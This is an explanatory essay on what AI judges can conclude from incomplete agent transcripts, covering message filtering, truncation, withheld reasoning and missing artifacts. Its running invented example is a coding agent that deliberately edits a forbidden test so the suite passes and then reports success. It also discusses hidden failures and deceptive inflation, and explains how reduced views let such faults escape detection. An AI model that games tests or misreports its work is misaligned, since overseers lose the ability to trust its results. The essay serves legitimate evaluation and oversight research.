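# What an AI judge can conclude from an incomplete transcript: filtering, truncation, missing reasoning and missing artifacts

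## From a run to a verdict: what the judge is shown

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a task, let it attempt the task, and score the attempt. Early tests of language models mostly paired one question with one answer. Many systems tested today are agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model reads the task, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A run is one attempt by one system at one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

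A run leaves a log, which is everything the evaluation software recorded about it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart CAISI and other evaluators, lists what a log can contain: the prompts, the model's replies and tool calls, its reasoning, the output of the tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The transcript is the part of the log that contains the run's messages and tool calls, in order. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for the complete record of an attempt, which it distinguishes from the outcome, the state the run leaves behind. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The reservation is an artifact, meaning anything a run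 leaves outside the conversation, such as an edited file or a screenshot.

Evaluators generally use a program to check the result when one can. Coding benchmarks, for example, run a test suite against the agent's code and record a pass or a fail. Programs can't easily check other things, such as whether the agent explained a refund clearly, stayed within its instructions, or found a shortcut to the right answer. For these, evaluators use a judge, which reads material from the run and returns a verdict such as pass, fail, flagged or cannot tell. The judge is a person or, when there are many runs to review, a language model. Some tools call an automated judge a scanner, a grader or an autograder.

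Judges are also useful where a check exists, because an accurate score can still mislead. In a case study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI found that about 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages each, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of a refusal. These runs counted as failures in the pass rate, but the transcripts showed that the model had not tried to solve the task. An agent can also pass a task by cheating, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI-assisted reading of transcripts as a way to find such cases.

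A judge sees only a view of the run, meaning the exact material from the run that someone has given it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) defines a judge as something that maps a view of a run to a verdict, with a stated confidence and a rationale. One view may contain every step, and another only the user's request and the agent's final reply. If a customer-service agent issues a correct refund but skips the required eligibility check, the second view is the same as it would be for a faultless run. The verdict is therefore primarily about the view, and how far it also applies to the run depends on what the view leaves out.

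Most of the gap between the run and what the judge sees comes from four kinds of loss. Evaluators filter out messages, so the judge never sees some whole turns of the conversation. Software cuts tool output, often keeping only the start of a long listing. Model providers withhold or summarise the model's reasoning, and evaluators sometimes remove the reasoning they do receive. Artifacts stay on the machine where the agent worked, so the judge has only the agent's description of them.

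### An invented run

In this invented example, a coding agent works on a program that mishandles leap years. Its system message, the standing instructions that come before the task, includes the line "Do not edit anything under tests/". The user asks the agent to fix the bug, and two attempts fail.

Before its next action, the model generates native reasoning, also called its chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model produces before its visible reply. In it, the model notes that replacing one date throughout the project would also change the expected answer in a test, and that the test would then pass. The agent runs the search-and-replace with a command that names no particular file, and prints a list of every changed line. The list is 240 lines long, about 9,000 characters, and the change to the test file starts at line 180. The agent runs the test suite, which passes. In its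 final message, it reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass.

The evaluator asks the judge whether the agent followed its instructions. The agent did not, and to find that out, a judge needs to see both the instruction not to edit the test file and the edit itself. The agent's reasoning also shows that the edit was deliberate. A copy of the test file from when the run ended would show whether the edit was still in place.

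### What reaches the log

Information is first lost at the tool, which returns only the output the command requests. If the agent had made the replacement without printing the changed lines, the edited text would be on disk but not in the transcript. The judge would still see the command, which would suggest that something had changed across the project, but could not tell which files.

The agent may not receive everything a tool returns, because the software that runs the agent may cap long output before passing it on. For Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists a field on each tool call for the bytes truncated, which the software fills in whenever it cuts output. The field shows that text is missing but not what it was. Unlike later cuts, this one also keeps the text from the agent. If the cap removed everything after line 150, the agent could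 not have learned from the printed list that it had changed a test, and only its reasoning would show that it knew.

In a long run, a judge may read more than the agent had in front of it at the time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and when a conversation approaches that limit the software may compact it. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods, including one that replaces the history with a summary and another that clears old reasoning and then old tool results, by default keeping the three most recent tool exchanges. Compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent software keeps the full message history. If the invented run had gone on for another hundred steps, the list of changed lines might have left the model's input before the model wrote the final report. A judge who took the omission for concealment would then be wrongly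 assuming that the agent could still see the list.

The log itself can be incomplete. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error. Evaluators can also turn off image logging. Inspect stores large blocks of content separately as attachments, so a program that reads the log without resolving them misses some of the logged text. Entries for activity inside the sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent works, stop at 100 lines of output, so a listing of exactly 100 lines may have been cut off. The invented list would be complete in the tool call's entry, but the sandbox entry would stop 80 lines before the edit.

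Some evidence never reaches the judge. Of the three agent models in *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study that predicts outcomes from agents' steps, only one exposed its reasoning. A count of reasoning tokens (the units of text that models read and write) may still show that reasoning took place when the reasoning itself is hidden. The log includes the test file's final contents only if somebody arranged to copy them there, and nobody can recover them from the sandbox after the evaluator deletes it.

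### From the log to the stored verdict

Evaluators next select what to judge, starting with which runs to include. When they assemble a database of logs, Dubois and colleagues drop empty and incomplete runs. This is sensible, but a judge would then never see a run that crashed just after a forbidden edit. Dubois and colleagues also check that every pairing of model and evaluation has the same number of runs, and a shortfall shows that some are missing.

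The next step is to select which messages the judge sees. Inspect Scout, a log-analysis library that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, includes a ready-made judge. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents the judge's default filter, which removes system messages and keeps everything else. This is harmless for many questions, but in the invented run it removes the ban on editing tests. The judge then reads about an agent that edited a test, with no rule against doing so, and might reasonably call the edit a normal part of fixing a bug. The scanner's settings record the filter, but the judge cannot see them, and the default prompt includes the messages, the question and the answer format but has no place for a note on what the filter removed.

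Software then turns the selected messages into text. Scout numbers them so that the judge can cite message 12 and a person can look it up. Many evaluators also shorten the material. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, the judge receives at most the first 600 characters of each tool result. If the whole transcript exceeds 12,000 characters, the program removes the middle and inserts a marker at the cut. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to abandon failing runs early, allows 900 characters for each tool result. The invented list averages under 40 characters a line, so a judge would see about 16 lines with the 600-character limit and 24 with the 900-character limit, well short of line 180. A marker would at least show that the list continued.

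The resulting text may still be too long for the judge's context window. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* handles this by splitting the transcript into segments, each sized to fit within 80% of the judge's available context. The judge answers the same question about each segment separately, and a rule merges the answers, for instance "yes if any segment got a yes". All the text is still there, but the judge can miss connections between segments. Suppose the evaluator has restored the system message and the run fills four segments, with the ban in the first and the edit in the last. When asked about each segment whether the agent broke its instructions, the judge never sees both facts together. It can reasonably answer no all four times, which makes the merged verdict no. The message numbers continue across segments, so the judge can still tell that a segment opening at message 214 is not the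 start of the run.

Scout stores the verdict as a value, the judge's original answer, an explanation, and references to the messages the judge cited. The stored result does not include the view the judge was shown. For the invented run, it could be a pass with a clear explanation and a correct citation of the message in which the test suite succeeds, so someone reading a table of results would have no reason to doubt it.

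The rules for storing verdicts can also hide problems in the judging. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* calls the judge twice on each run and stores a pass if the two calls disagree, which happened in about 2% of cases, so a stored pass can hide a disagreement. If the program cannot parse a response, it stores a fail with a confidence of zero, so a stored fail can be a formatting error, though the zero is a sign of this.

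Some facts of the invented run are easier to lose than others. The test suite's success is brief, comes late, and is repeated in the agent's own report, so it survives nearly every reduction described above. The ban appears only once, at the beginning. The edit is deep inside a long listing, the provider may never release the reasoning, and the file is outside the conversation. The example was built to have this pattern, and real runs need not follow it. But agents tend to end with a summary of what went well, so a reduced view that keeps the summary and omits the work is biased towards the agent's account.

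### Why evaluators reduce the view on purpose

Cost is the most obvious reason to show the judge only part of a transcript. In its case study, UK AISI had a language model scan 90 transcripts, ten failed attempts from each of nine models, at about £30 per scanner and £300 in total. At the same rate, running one scanner over all 6,390 transcripts would have cost around £2,100. That is probably an overestimate, because failed attempts tend to be the longest, but it covers only one question, and evaluators usually have several. Restricting the judge to certain message types or to the last few messages lowers the cost, and Dubois and colleagues list both as ways to reduce the input.

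Length is a separate constraint, because a transcript can be too long for the judge's context window whatever the budget. Most of the transcripts in the UK AISI study had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses records that are too long to send to a judge directly and are full of web pages, error traces and repeated tool responses. Its program removes the repetition, then shrinks the longest outputs, beginning with the steps it ranks as least important, until the record fits a fixed length limit. Whether this is safe depends on the ranking. Showing a judge less can also improve its judgments. UK AISI first scanned whole transcripts but found that scanning one message at a time was more reliable. Those scanners read only the agent's commentary, without tool calls or reasoning,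 which is enough to spot a refusal but would fail on the invented run, where the commentary is the misleading part.

Some content is removed to protect privacy rather than to shorten the transcript. Both the guide by Dubois and colleagues and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* put this step before the analysis begins. How much relevant evidence is lost depends on the question the judge has to answer. If the question is whether an agent gave one customer's address to another, deleting every address removes the evidence, but using a consistent placeholder for each customer would preserve it.

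Evaluators may also hide which model produced the run. Dubois and colleagues warn that automated judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. The judge in *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) accordingly compares runs labelled A to D, with no model names. Hiding the name removes almost no evidence, since few questions about a run depend on who made the model. However, a judge familiar with a model's style may still recognise it. One of the nine models in the UK AISI study, for example, used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages.

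## What can be inferred when part of the record is missing

### Runs that look the same to the judge

The message filter, the 600-character limit and every other step between a run and its judge form one function, V, which takes a run and returns the view, the text the judge sees. If V returns the same text for a faulty run and a clean one, a judge that has only this text is equally likely to flag either run. A stronger model or a majority vote over several calls can't distinguish the two runs either, because the input is still the same.

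We can pair the invented run with a second one that has the same command, the same final report and another list of 240 changed lines, all in ordinary source files. If the reasoning is withheld and the two lists are the same up to the 600-character cut, the two views are identical, so no judge can tell which agent edited a test.

Mohammadi states the argument in this form and adds a measure called paired discrimination, which is a judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the same runs without the fault. If a fault doesn't change what the judge sees, the expected difference is zero, and an experiment with inserted faults confirmed this. Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, can still look high, because a judge that flags 40% of everything it reads has a recall of 40% on faults it can't see.

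The argument does not cover a judge that can open the test file or query a database, because that judge has evidence besides the text. General knowledge is also evidence, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes it as partial and unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages did not establish the cost. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When shown the passages, the same judge pointed to a price range in the first one. General knowledge of building costs would not have helped, because the mistake was about what the passages contained.

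Using a better judge did not make up for the missing source either. On a benchmark of labelled claims, the best of three judges without the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source reached 0.775. These were single answers rather than agent runs, but the same reasoning applies to agent runs.

A judge can use the same reasoning to check any view by considering all the runs that would have produced it. If the evaluator's question has the same answer for every such run, the view is enough to answer it. If the answers differ, the judge can only estimate which kind of run is more common.

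### Why a shorter view can still help

The data processing inequality in information theory is a more general version of this limit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here X can be the full record, Y whether the run is faulty, and t the cut. No processing of the record can increase its mutual information with whether the run is faulty.

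A cut therefore never improves an ideal judge's expected accuracy. With the full record, the judge could make the cut itself and return the verdict it would have reached on the shorter version, so it can't do worse on average. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) notes that the inequality assumes a perfectly rational observer and holds on average. In a particular run, a cut may remove a misleading passage and so turn a wrong verdict into a right one.

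For the inequality to hold, the cut must also depend only on the record. If an engineer who already knows where the fault is picks ten messages around it, the choice of messages reveals some of what the engineer knows. A judge that does well on such excerpts may do much worse on excerpts that a program selects.

Unlike an ideal judge, a real judge can benefit from processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. The encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, and a reader with unlimited computing power could recover it, but any other reader will learn far more from the decrypted version. They therefore define usable information relative to what a given reader can compute, and by that definition processing can create it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the related example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a small input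 into output that looks random to any observer with limited computing time. Processing can therefore also give such an observer more to deal with but nothing useful to learn.

Longer input in itself makes language models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and code. Performance fell substantially as the input grew, even when a model could recite all the relevant evidence word for word, and even when the added text was only blank space. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the problem in newer models too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a constrained set of outputs, all lost accuracy as the context grew and made least use of evidence near the middle.

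A well-chosen cut can save a judge a lot of reading with little effect on its results. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, while burying the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. But these cuts kept the deciding passage. When a judge does better with a shorter view, the improvement reflects how that judge reads, and a better reader might have found something in the removed text.

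### Four kinds of conclusion

Evaluators ask judges to conclude that something happened, that something did not happen, that the result is correct, or that the model acted for a particular reason. Removing part of a transcript can leave enough evidence for one of these conclusions but not for another.

If the transcript shows an agent taking an action, the judge can usually conclude that the action happened even when other parts are missing. For example, if the judge can see line 180 of the invented list, where the change to the test file begins, then the agent edited the test, whatever the missing parts of the run contain. The evidence has to be the tool's output, though, because the agent's final message that all tests pass establishes only that the agent made that claim.

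Evaluators usually want to know whether an act was a violation, which depends on whether the agent had permission. Suppose that after the second failed attempt the user had written, "The date in the test is wrong too, go ahead and change it", and that the evaluation's rules let users relax the ban. If a filter drops that message, the judge sees a clear breach of the rule and wrongly flags a run in which the agent did as it was told. One line of tool output can be enough to prove the act, but anyone who wants to report a violation needs every message that could have authorised the act. Missing records can also make a claim about the final state wrong, because the agent may have undone the edit later.

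To conclude that something did not happen, a judge needs to see every place where it could have happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives two examples of an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In the first, the log does not mention a package, and the agent may have skipped the installation or tried it, failed and suppressed the error message. In the second, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so the lack of output may mean that the installation worked. An empty log is compatible with success, failure and no attempt, depending on how the tool reports and what the agent did with its output.

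A judge can rule out an action without the full record if the part it has covers every way the agent could have taken that action. For example, a complete list of tool calls, even without their output, is enough to show that an agent never called the refund tool. If the agent also had a command line, the list is no longer enough to rule out a refund, because a script could have issued one.

A detector can also find every instance of what it looks for and still miss other relevant behavior. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. One of their detectors looked for agents that repeated a calculation. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and the model used 6 without repeating the call or mentioning the error. The detector correctly recorded no repeated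 calculation, but it would be wrong to infer that the agent had not recovered from the error. Claude Opus 4.8 made such silent replacements in 57% of the cases where the data showed which value it went on to use, and Mistral Large 3 in 85%. These shares are approximate because human annotators found that the rule for identifying silent replacements missed many of them.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, build the coverage requirement into their procedure. Their agent sets hotel prices, and they look for faults in parts of its pricing policy under different levels of demand. A part that the agent seldom uses can be broken without affecting the record, so they check whether the agent used that part often enough before they check whether its behaviour changed. Of 72 combinations of policy part and demand level, 17 failed the first check. For these, the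 procedure reports neither a fault nor the absence of one.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether the result is correct, because that depends on the artifact or the end state. In a chemistry task, Adeniji and colleagues had a lookup tool sometimes return the wrong value for a molecule, and the models used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases that could be decided. A judge reading only the messages would see a lookup followed by sound arithmetic. The experimenters knew the answer was wrong because they had kept the true values. The right check on the artifact can settle correctness without any transcript. In the invented run, the test suite passes because the agent changed a test, so the pass does not show that the result is correct.

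A conclusion about why the model acted is the hardest to support, because different reasons can produce the same actions. The agent in the invented run might have forgotten that its search-and-replace would reach the tests. Its reasoning rules that out only if it accurately describes how the model decided. Similarly, in the silent corrections, a model that used 6 may have noticed the calculator's error or ignored the calculator altogether. Causes outside the model are also hard to establish. *DiagEval* (2026) studies agents that test software by operating its interface. When such an agent fails a task, the software may be broken or the agent may have missed a route that works. Reading the run more closely can't settle this, because it shows only the route the agent took, so the method restarts from selected points and tries others.

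### How much a clean verdict is worth

When a judge can't see enough to determine whether a run is faulty, its verdict can still change the probability that the run is faulty. Suppose 10% of 1,000 runs are faulty, and the judge can see the fault in half of those. It flags 90% of the runs whose fault it can see and 5% of clean runs (its false-alarm rate). It also flags 5% of the runs whose fault it can't see, because they look clean.

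| Type of run | Runs | Flagged | Clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Faulty, fault visible | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Faulty, fault invisible | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 92.5 | 907.5 |

On the reduced view, 52.5 of the 907.5 runs with a clean verdict are faulty, or 5.8%. If every fault were visible, 10 of 865 runs with a clean verdict would be faulty, or 1.2%. A clean verdict on the reduced view still lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 5.8%, but the remaining risk is about five times what the judge's 90% recall would suggest.

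In general, write p for the share of runs that are faulty, v for the share of faults that are visible, r for recall on visible faults and f for the false-alarm rate. Then the share of all runs that are faulty but get a clean verdict is

m = p[v(1 − r) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

and the chance of a fault after a clean verdict is m / [m + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. With no visible faults (v = 0), this equals p, so the verdict has changed nothing. With perfect recall on visible faults (r = 1), it is still 5.3% in the example, barely better than 5.8%. If the evaluator keeps the same judge and raises the share of visible faults from half to three quarters, the risk falls to 3.5%. At this point, showing the judge more is worth much more than improving the judge.

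Invisible faults also make a flag weaker evidence that a run is faulty. About 51% of the flagged runs in the table are faulty, compared with 67% if all faults were visible. When faults are rare, the share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged none of 100 clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of that judge's flags could be correct.

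The example assumes that invisible faults occur in the same kinds of runs as clean behaviour. If the faults are concentrated in refund cases, for example, and the judge tends to flag refunds more often than other cases, it will flag more than 5% of the invisible faults. It would then miss fewer faults, but it would flag clean refunds just as often as faulty ones. The value of v is also usually unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a sample of runs judged on the complete record.

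### Estimating a rate when some runs have no verdict

Evaluators often want a rate across many runs rather than a verdict on each. Suppose there are 200 runs and 40 cannot be judged, perhaps because the transcripts are too long or the logs are damaged. The judge flags 8 of the other 160, and assume for now that all 160 verdicts are right. The fault rate among the judged runs is then 5%. Without knowing more about the other 40, an evaluator can conclude only that the rate across all 200 is between 4% (8 of 200, if none of the 40 is faulty) and 24% (48 of 200, if all of them are).

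This range is 20 percentage points wide, which equals the share of runs without a verdict. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach to missing data in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The statistician William Cochran had used the same kind of worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953, but according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) he gave them up because the results were often so conservative. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves, however, that bounds of this kind are the narrowest the observed data can support without further assumptions.

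Software can hide the range by filling in the missing verdicts. A program that stores a pass whenever it can't judge a run will report 4%, the lowest possible rate. One that stores a fail will report 24%, the highest. The program in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* stores a fail when it can't parse a response.

The range is also valid only if the 160 verdicts are correct. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate, like the one in the earlier example, would flag 8 of 160 clean runs on average, so all 8 flags could be false alarms. The range covers only these 200 runs, so a claim about the agent's future behavior also has to allow for sampling error.

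To get from the range to the single figure of 5%, an evaluator needs an assumption about why the verdicts are missing. The standard classification comes from Donald Rubin, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it plainly. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing, as when a disk failure destroys 40 logs regardless of what is in them. In that case 5% is a fair estimate. Data are missing at random if the probability depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. They are missing not at random if, even after accounting for those records, the probability depends on the unseen values, which here means whether the unjudged runs are faulty. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps, and missing at random is one of the conditions. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*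 (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows that people have used the term inconsistently, so it is safer to state exactly what the gaps are assumed to depend on.

The estimated fault rate depends on what we assume about the runs without a verdict. Suppose 120 of the 200 runs are short, and the judge reads all of them and flags 2. The other 80 are long, and the judge can read only 40 of them, flagging 6. Dividing the 8 flagged runs by the 160 it read gives a fault rate of 5%. But if the gaps depend on length alone, the unread long runs should have the same 15% fault rate as the long runs it read. That implies 12 faulty long runs and 2 faulty short ones, or 7% overall. Under this assumption, the data are missing at random in Rubin's sense, but the simple calculation is still wrong because it gives the long runs too little weight.

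Even 7% may be too low, because runs of similar length can differ in ways that affect both their faults and their chance of being judged. A stuck agent repeats itself, fills the context window and tries things it otherwise would not. In the arithmetic experiment, Adeniji and colleagues found that one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was right in 83.1% of all its runs but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. The difference comes from 79 runs that hit the step limit and 49 that stopped without answering. Dropping these unfinished runs as missing data would have overstated the model's accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

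Long runs also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. If each calculator call has a 15% chance of returning a wrong value, a run with three calls has a 39% chance of at least one wrong value, and a run with twenty calls has a 96% chance. Nemotron's accuracy differed by about 26 points between runs with and without a wrong value, but much of this gap arose because struggling runs make more calls. When Adeniji and colleagues compared runs by whether the first call was wrong, which is a matter of chance, the gap was 8.4 points. The same pattern probably affects judging, since a long run is more likely to contain a fault and more likely to exceed the judge's limit.

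Sorting the gaps by cause can narrow the range without assuming that all of them are unrelated to what is being measured. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a survey of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection, which is unrelated to a person's HIV status. Suppose 25 of the 40 unjudged runs were lost to server failures unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Excluding them leaves 175 runs, of which between 8 and 23 are faulty, so the range narrows to 4.6–13.1%.

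The claim that a failure is unrelated needs evidence, and the timing of the failure can provide some. Server errors ended 340 of 1,000 runs with Mistral Large 3, and 319 of those errors came before the agent had received any tool output. Those 319 errors could not have depended on whether the calculator later gave a wrong value. They could still have depended on the question, because in most of these cases the model had replied in prose where the software required a tool call.

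### Choosing or training a model on partial views

The errors described so far become more serious when someone uses the verdicts to choose between models. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of tasks and the judge scores it at 80%. Model B succeeds on 70%, but its failures tend to occur where the judge can't see them, and the judge scores it at 85%. An evaluator who goes by these scores will choose B. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result that if the option with the best judged score is not truly the best, its evaluation error must be more favourable than the best option's by at least the difference in their true performance. Here B's error is 15 points more favourable, and the evaluator loses 10 points of true performance by choosing it.

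The result comes from Lang and colleagues, who study it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the model more likely to behave in the ways they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluator sees everything that happens. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the evaluator sees an observation of each run and has beliefs about which runs could have produced it. The evaluator prefers the observation with the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard training ignores the difference between the observation and the run, so it finds the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that looks best to the evaluator.

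Their main theorem is that if that policy is not truly the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the policy's runs by more on average than the best policy's, and the policy looks better overall. Overjustification means that the evaluator underestimates the policy's runs by less, but its true performance is worse because it has spent effort on making a good impression. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

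The theorem follows because a policy's judged value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher judged value than the best policy but a lower true value, so its average overestimate must be higher than the best policy's or its average underestimate must be lower. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation and that training uses unlimited comparisons.

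The two installation examples show that an evaluator can be too trusting or too suspicious of an empty log. Where the agent can suppress error messages, an evaluator who is too trusting will prefer an empty log to one with an error, and training teaches the agent to hide failures. Where the installer prints nothing on success, an evaluator who is too suspicious rewards the agent for printing long reports that the evaluator would rather not read. The evaluator's scepticism therefore has to match how often an empty log really does mean failure, and increasing it does not always help.

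Lang and colleagues then ask whether training could correct for the evaluator's partial view if the evaluator's beliefs were known exactly. Sometimes it can, but in other cases different accounts of what the evaluator values fit all the feedback equally well, however many comparisons there are. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors along the way. The feedback therefore fixes only an average value for the two outcomes, and it can't rule out that the evaluator is happy with suppression. The equal-view argument thus limits what a learner can infer from verdicts, as well as what a judge can infer from a run. In four small simulations based on the two examples, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues also prove that, without this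 ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the evaluator is idealised, since real people do not compute expected values over every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which continues this line of work, instead models evaluators as forming beliefs about a run's relevant features. It also distinguishes an evaluator who did not see the whole run from one who saw it but could not assess it. This distinction applies to AI judges too, because showing a judge more of the run helps only with the first problem.

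The gap between judged and true value disappears in one special case, when an evaluator knows exactly how a policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Such an evaluator can calculate the policy's expected performance without observing any runs. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, and even then the evaluator would be right only about the average and would not know which runs had failed.

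## Selecting messages and judging from the final reply

The simplest way to shorten a view is to leave out whole messages. An evaluator can keep the messages of one participant, the last few messages, the messages that match a search, or one piece of the transcript at a time. The most drastic selection keeps only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Whether a judge can still answer a question depends on where in the run the deciding evidence would appear.

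### Selecting by role

Every message in a transcript has a role. System messages contain standing instructions, user messages contain requests, assistant messages contain the model's prose and tool calls, and tool messages contain what the tools returned.

Inspect Scout filters messages twice. The first filter selects which roles Scout loads. Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* presents this mainly as a way to save time, since Scout skips messages the judge won't see. For example, an evaluator checking whether an agent swore can load only the assistant messages. The second filter applies when Scout converts the loaded messages to text. It has separate switches for system messages, reasoning, and tool calls with their output. By default, it removes system messages and keeps the rest.

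An evaluator who asks for all messages does not get the system message. The setting "all" loads it, but the second filter then removes it by default. An evaluator who writes a judge from scratch may have the same problem, because the function that Meridian Labs' *Scanners* recommends for presenting a transcript to a model also removes the system message by default.

A judge that sees only the assistant messages can tell whether the agent refused, claimed success or called a particular tool, but not whether the call worked or the claim was true. An example in UK AISI's *Scanners* searches assistant messages for the words "password", "secret" and "token". That search would miss a password that a tool printed and the agent never repeated.

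Tool messages are useful for answering questions about the environment. An example in Meridian Labs' *Examples* looks for commands the agent tried to use that were not installed, and the error message in the tool output is enough to show this. The example still loads every message because it also reports which assistant message contained the failed call.

The *filterRun()* function in Mastra, a framework for building agents, can also filter by tool, keeping only calls to the tools that the evaluator names. Mastra's example for judging file edits keeps calls to three tools, which write, change and view files. The agent in the invented run changed the test with a search-and-replace on the command line, so this filter would remove both the command and the list of changed lines. It would keep text messages, including the agent's report that the bug is fixed. A judge could then assess how well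 the agent used the editing tools, but not whether it edited a test.

The same settings can also produce different views in different versions of the software. Scout's release notes say that a February 2026 change makes it apply a judge's content filter when an evaluator uses that judge to score runs inside Inspect (Meridian Labs, 2026). Verdicts from before and after the update may therefore rest on different views, even if nobody edited the judge.

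### Questions about disobeyed instructions

Scout's default view shows what the agent did, but the only instructions it shows are those in the user's messages. If the rule is in the system message, as in the invented run, the judge will probably miss the violation.

The default can also cause false alarms, because system messages grant permissions as well as set limits. Suppose the system message tells the agent to update the tests whenever it changes the code, and the user asks only for a bug fix. A judge that sees the request and the edited test, but not the system message, may flag the edit as unrequested.

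Kumar and colleagues tested a similar case with IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements, such as a word limit or a format, a program can check. They removed these requirements from the users' requests, as if they had been in a system message, and showed a judge the remaining text with 300 responses. A model then revised its responses according to the judge's reports. The revisions fixed 28 violations but introduced 66, which lowered the share of satisfied requirements by 8.0 percentage points. In two repeats of the experiment, the share fell by 8.0 and 8.4 points. When the model was told to revise without a report, the share rose by 5.9 points. When the judge saw the responses without any request, the share fell by 12.0 points, so seeing the rest of the request prevented at most a modest part of the damage.

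These figures measure the harm from acting on a judge's reports, not the accuracy of its verdicts, and they come from single responses. But they suggest that a judge without the instructions overlooks violations and also applies a standard of its own. In a larger test where the judge saw only the response, the revisions broke 331 requirements. The judge had complained about 185 of these, even though the original response satisfied them.

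Showing the judge a random 63% of the requirements raised the share of satisfied requirements by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 when the judge saw them all. But these figures are averages over many requirements. If an evaluation depends on a single ban, a view that omits the ban is useless for it, however many other instructions the view includes.

An evaluator who uses Scout can fix the problem by switching the system messages back on. The evaluator can also write the rule into the question, and Meridian Labs lets a program write a separate question for each transcript. Putting the rule in the question keeps the judge's view of the transcript short, but the judge then checks only the rules that the evaluator thought to include.

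### Windows at the start or end of a run

A window keeps a continuous stretch of the transcript. Dubois and colleagues give the last ten messages as an example, and Mastra's filter can keep the most recent messages up to a chosen number. Mastra counts them after applying its other filters, so the 20 messages it keeps may come from a much longer stretch of the run.

The end of a run shows how the agent finished, what it reported and often what it checked just before that. In the invented run, the search-and-replace, the test suite and the final message all come near the end. A window of the last ten messages would probably include the forbidden edit but leave out the ban, which comes at the beginning.

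Scout has a related option for runs in which the agent software compacted the history. An evaluator can keep only the messages that the model received in its last call, which is roughly what the model could see when it wrote the final report. This works well for checking whether the report was consistent with those messages, but poorly for checking whether the agent broke a rule 300 messages earlier.

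A judge can also read from the start and stop when it finds what it is looking for. This saves money and is safe if the question is whether something ever happened. Dubois and colleagues decided against it for a judge that looks for refusals in cybersecurity tasks, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Their judge sorts runs into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal in which it never tries.

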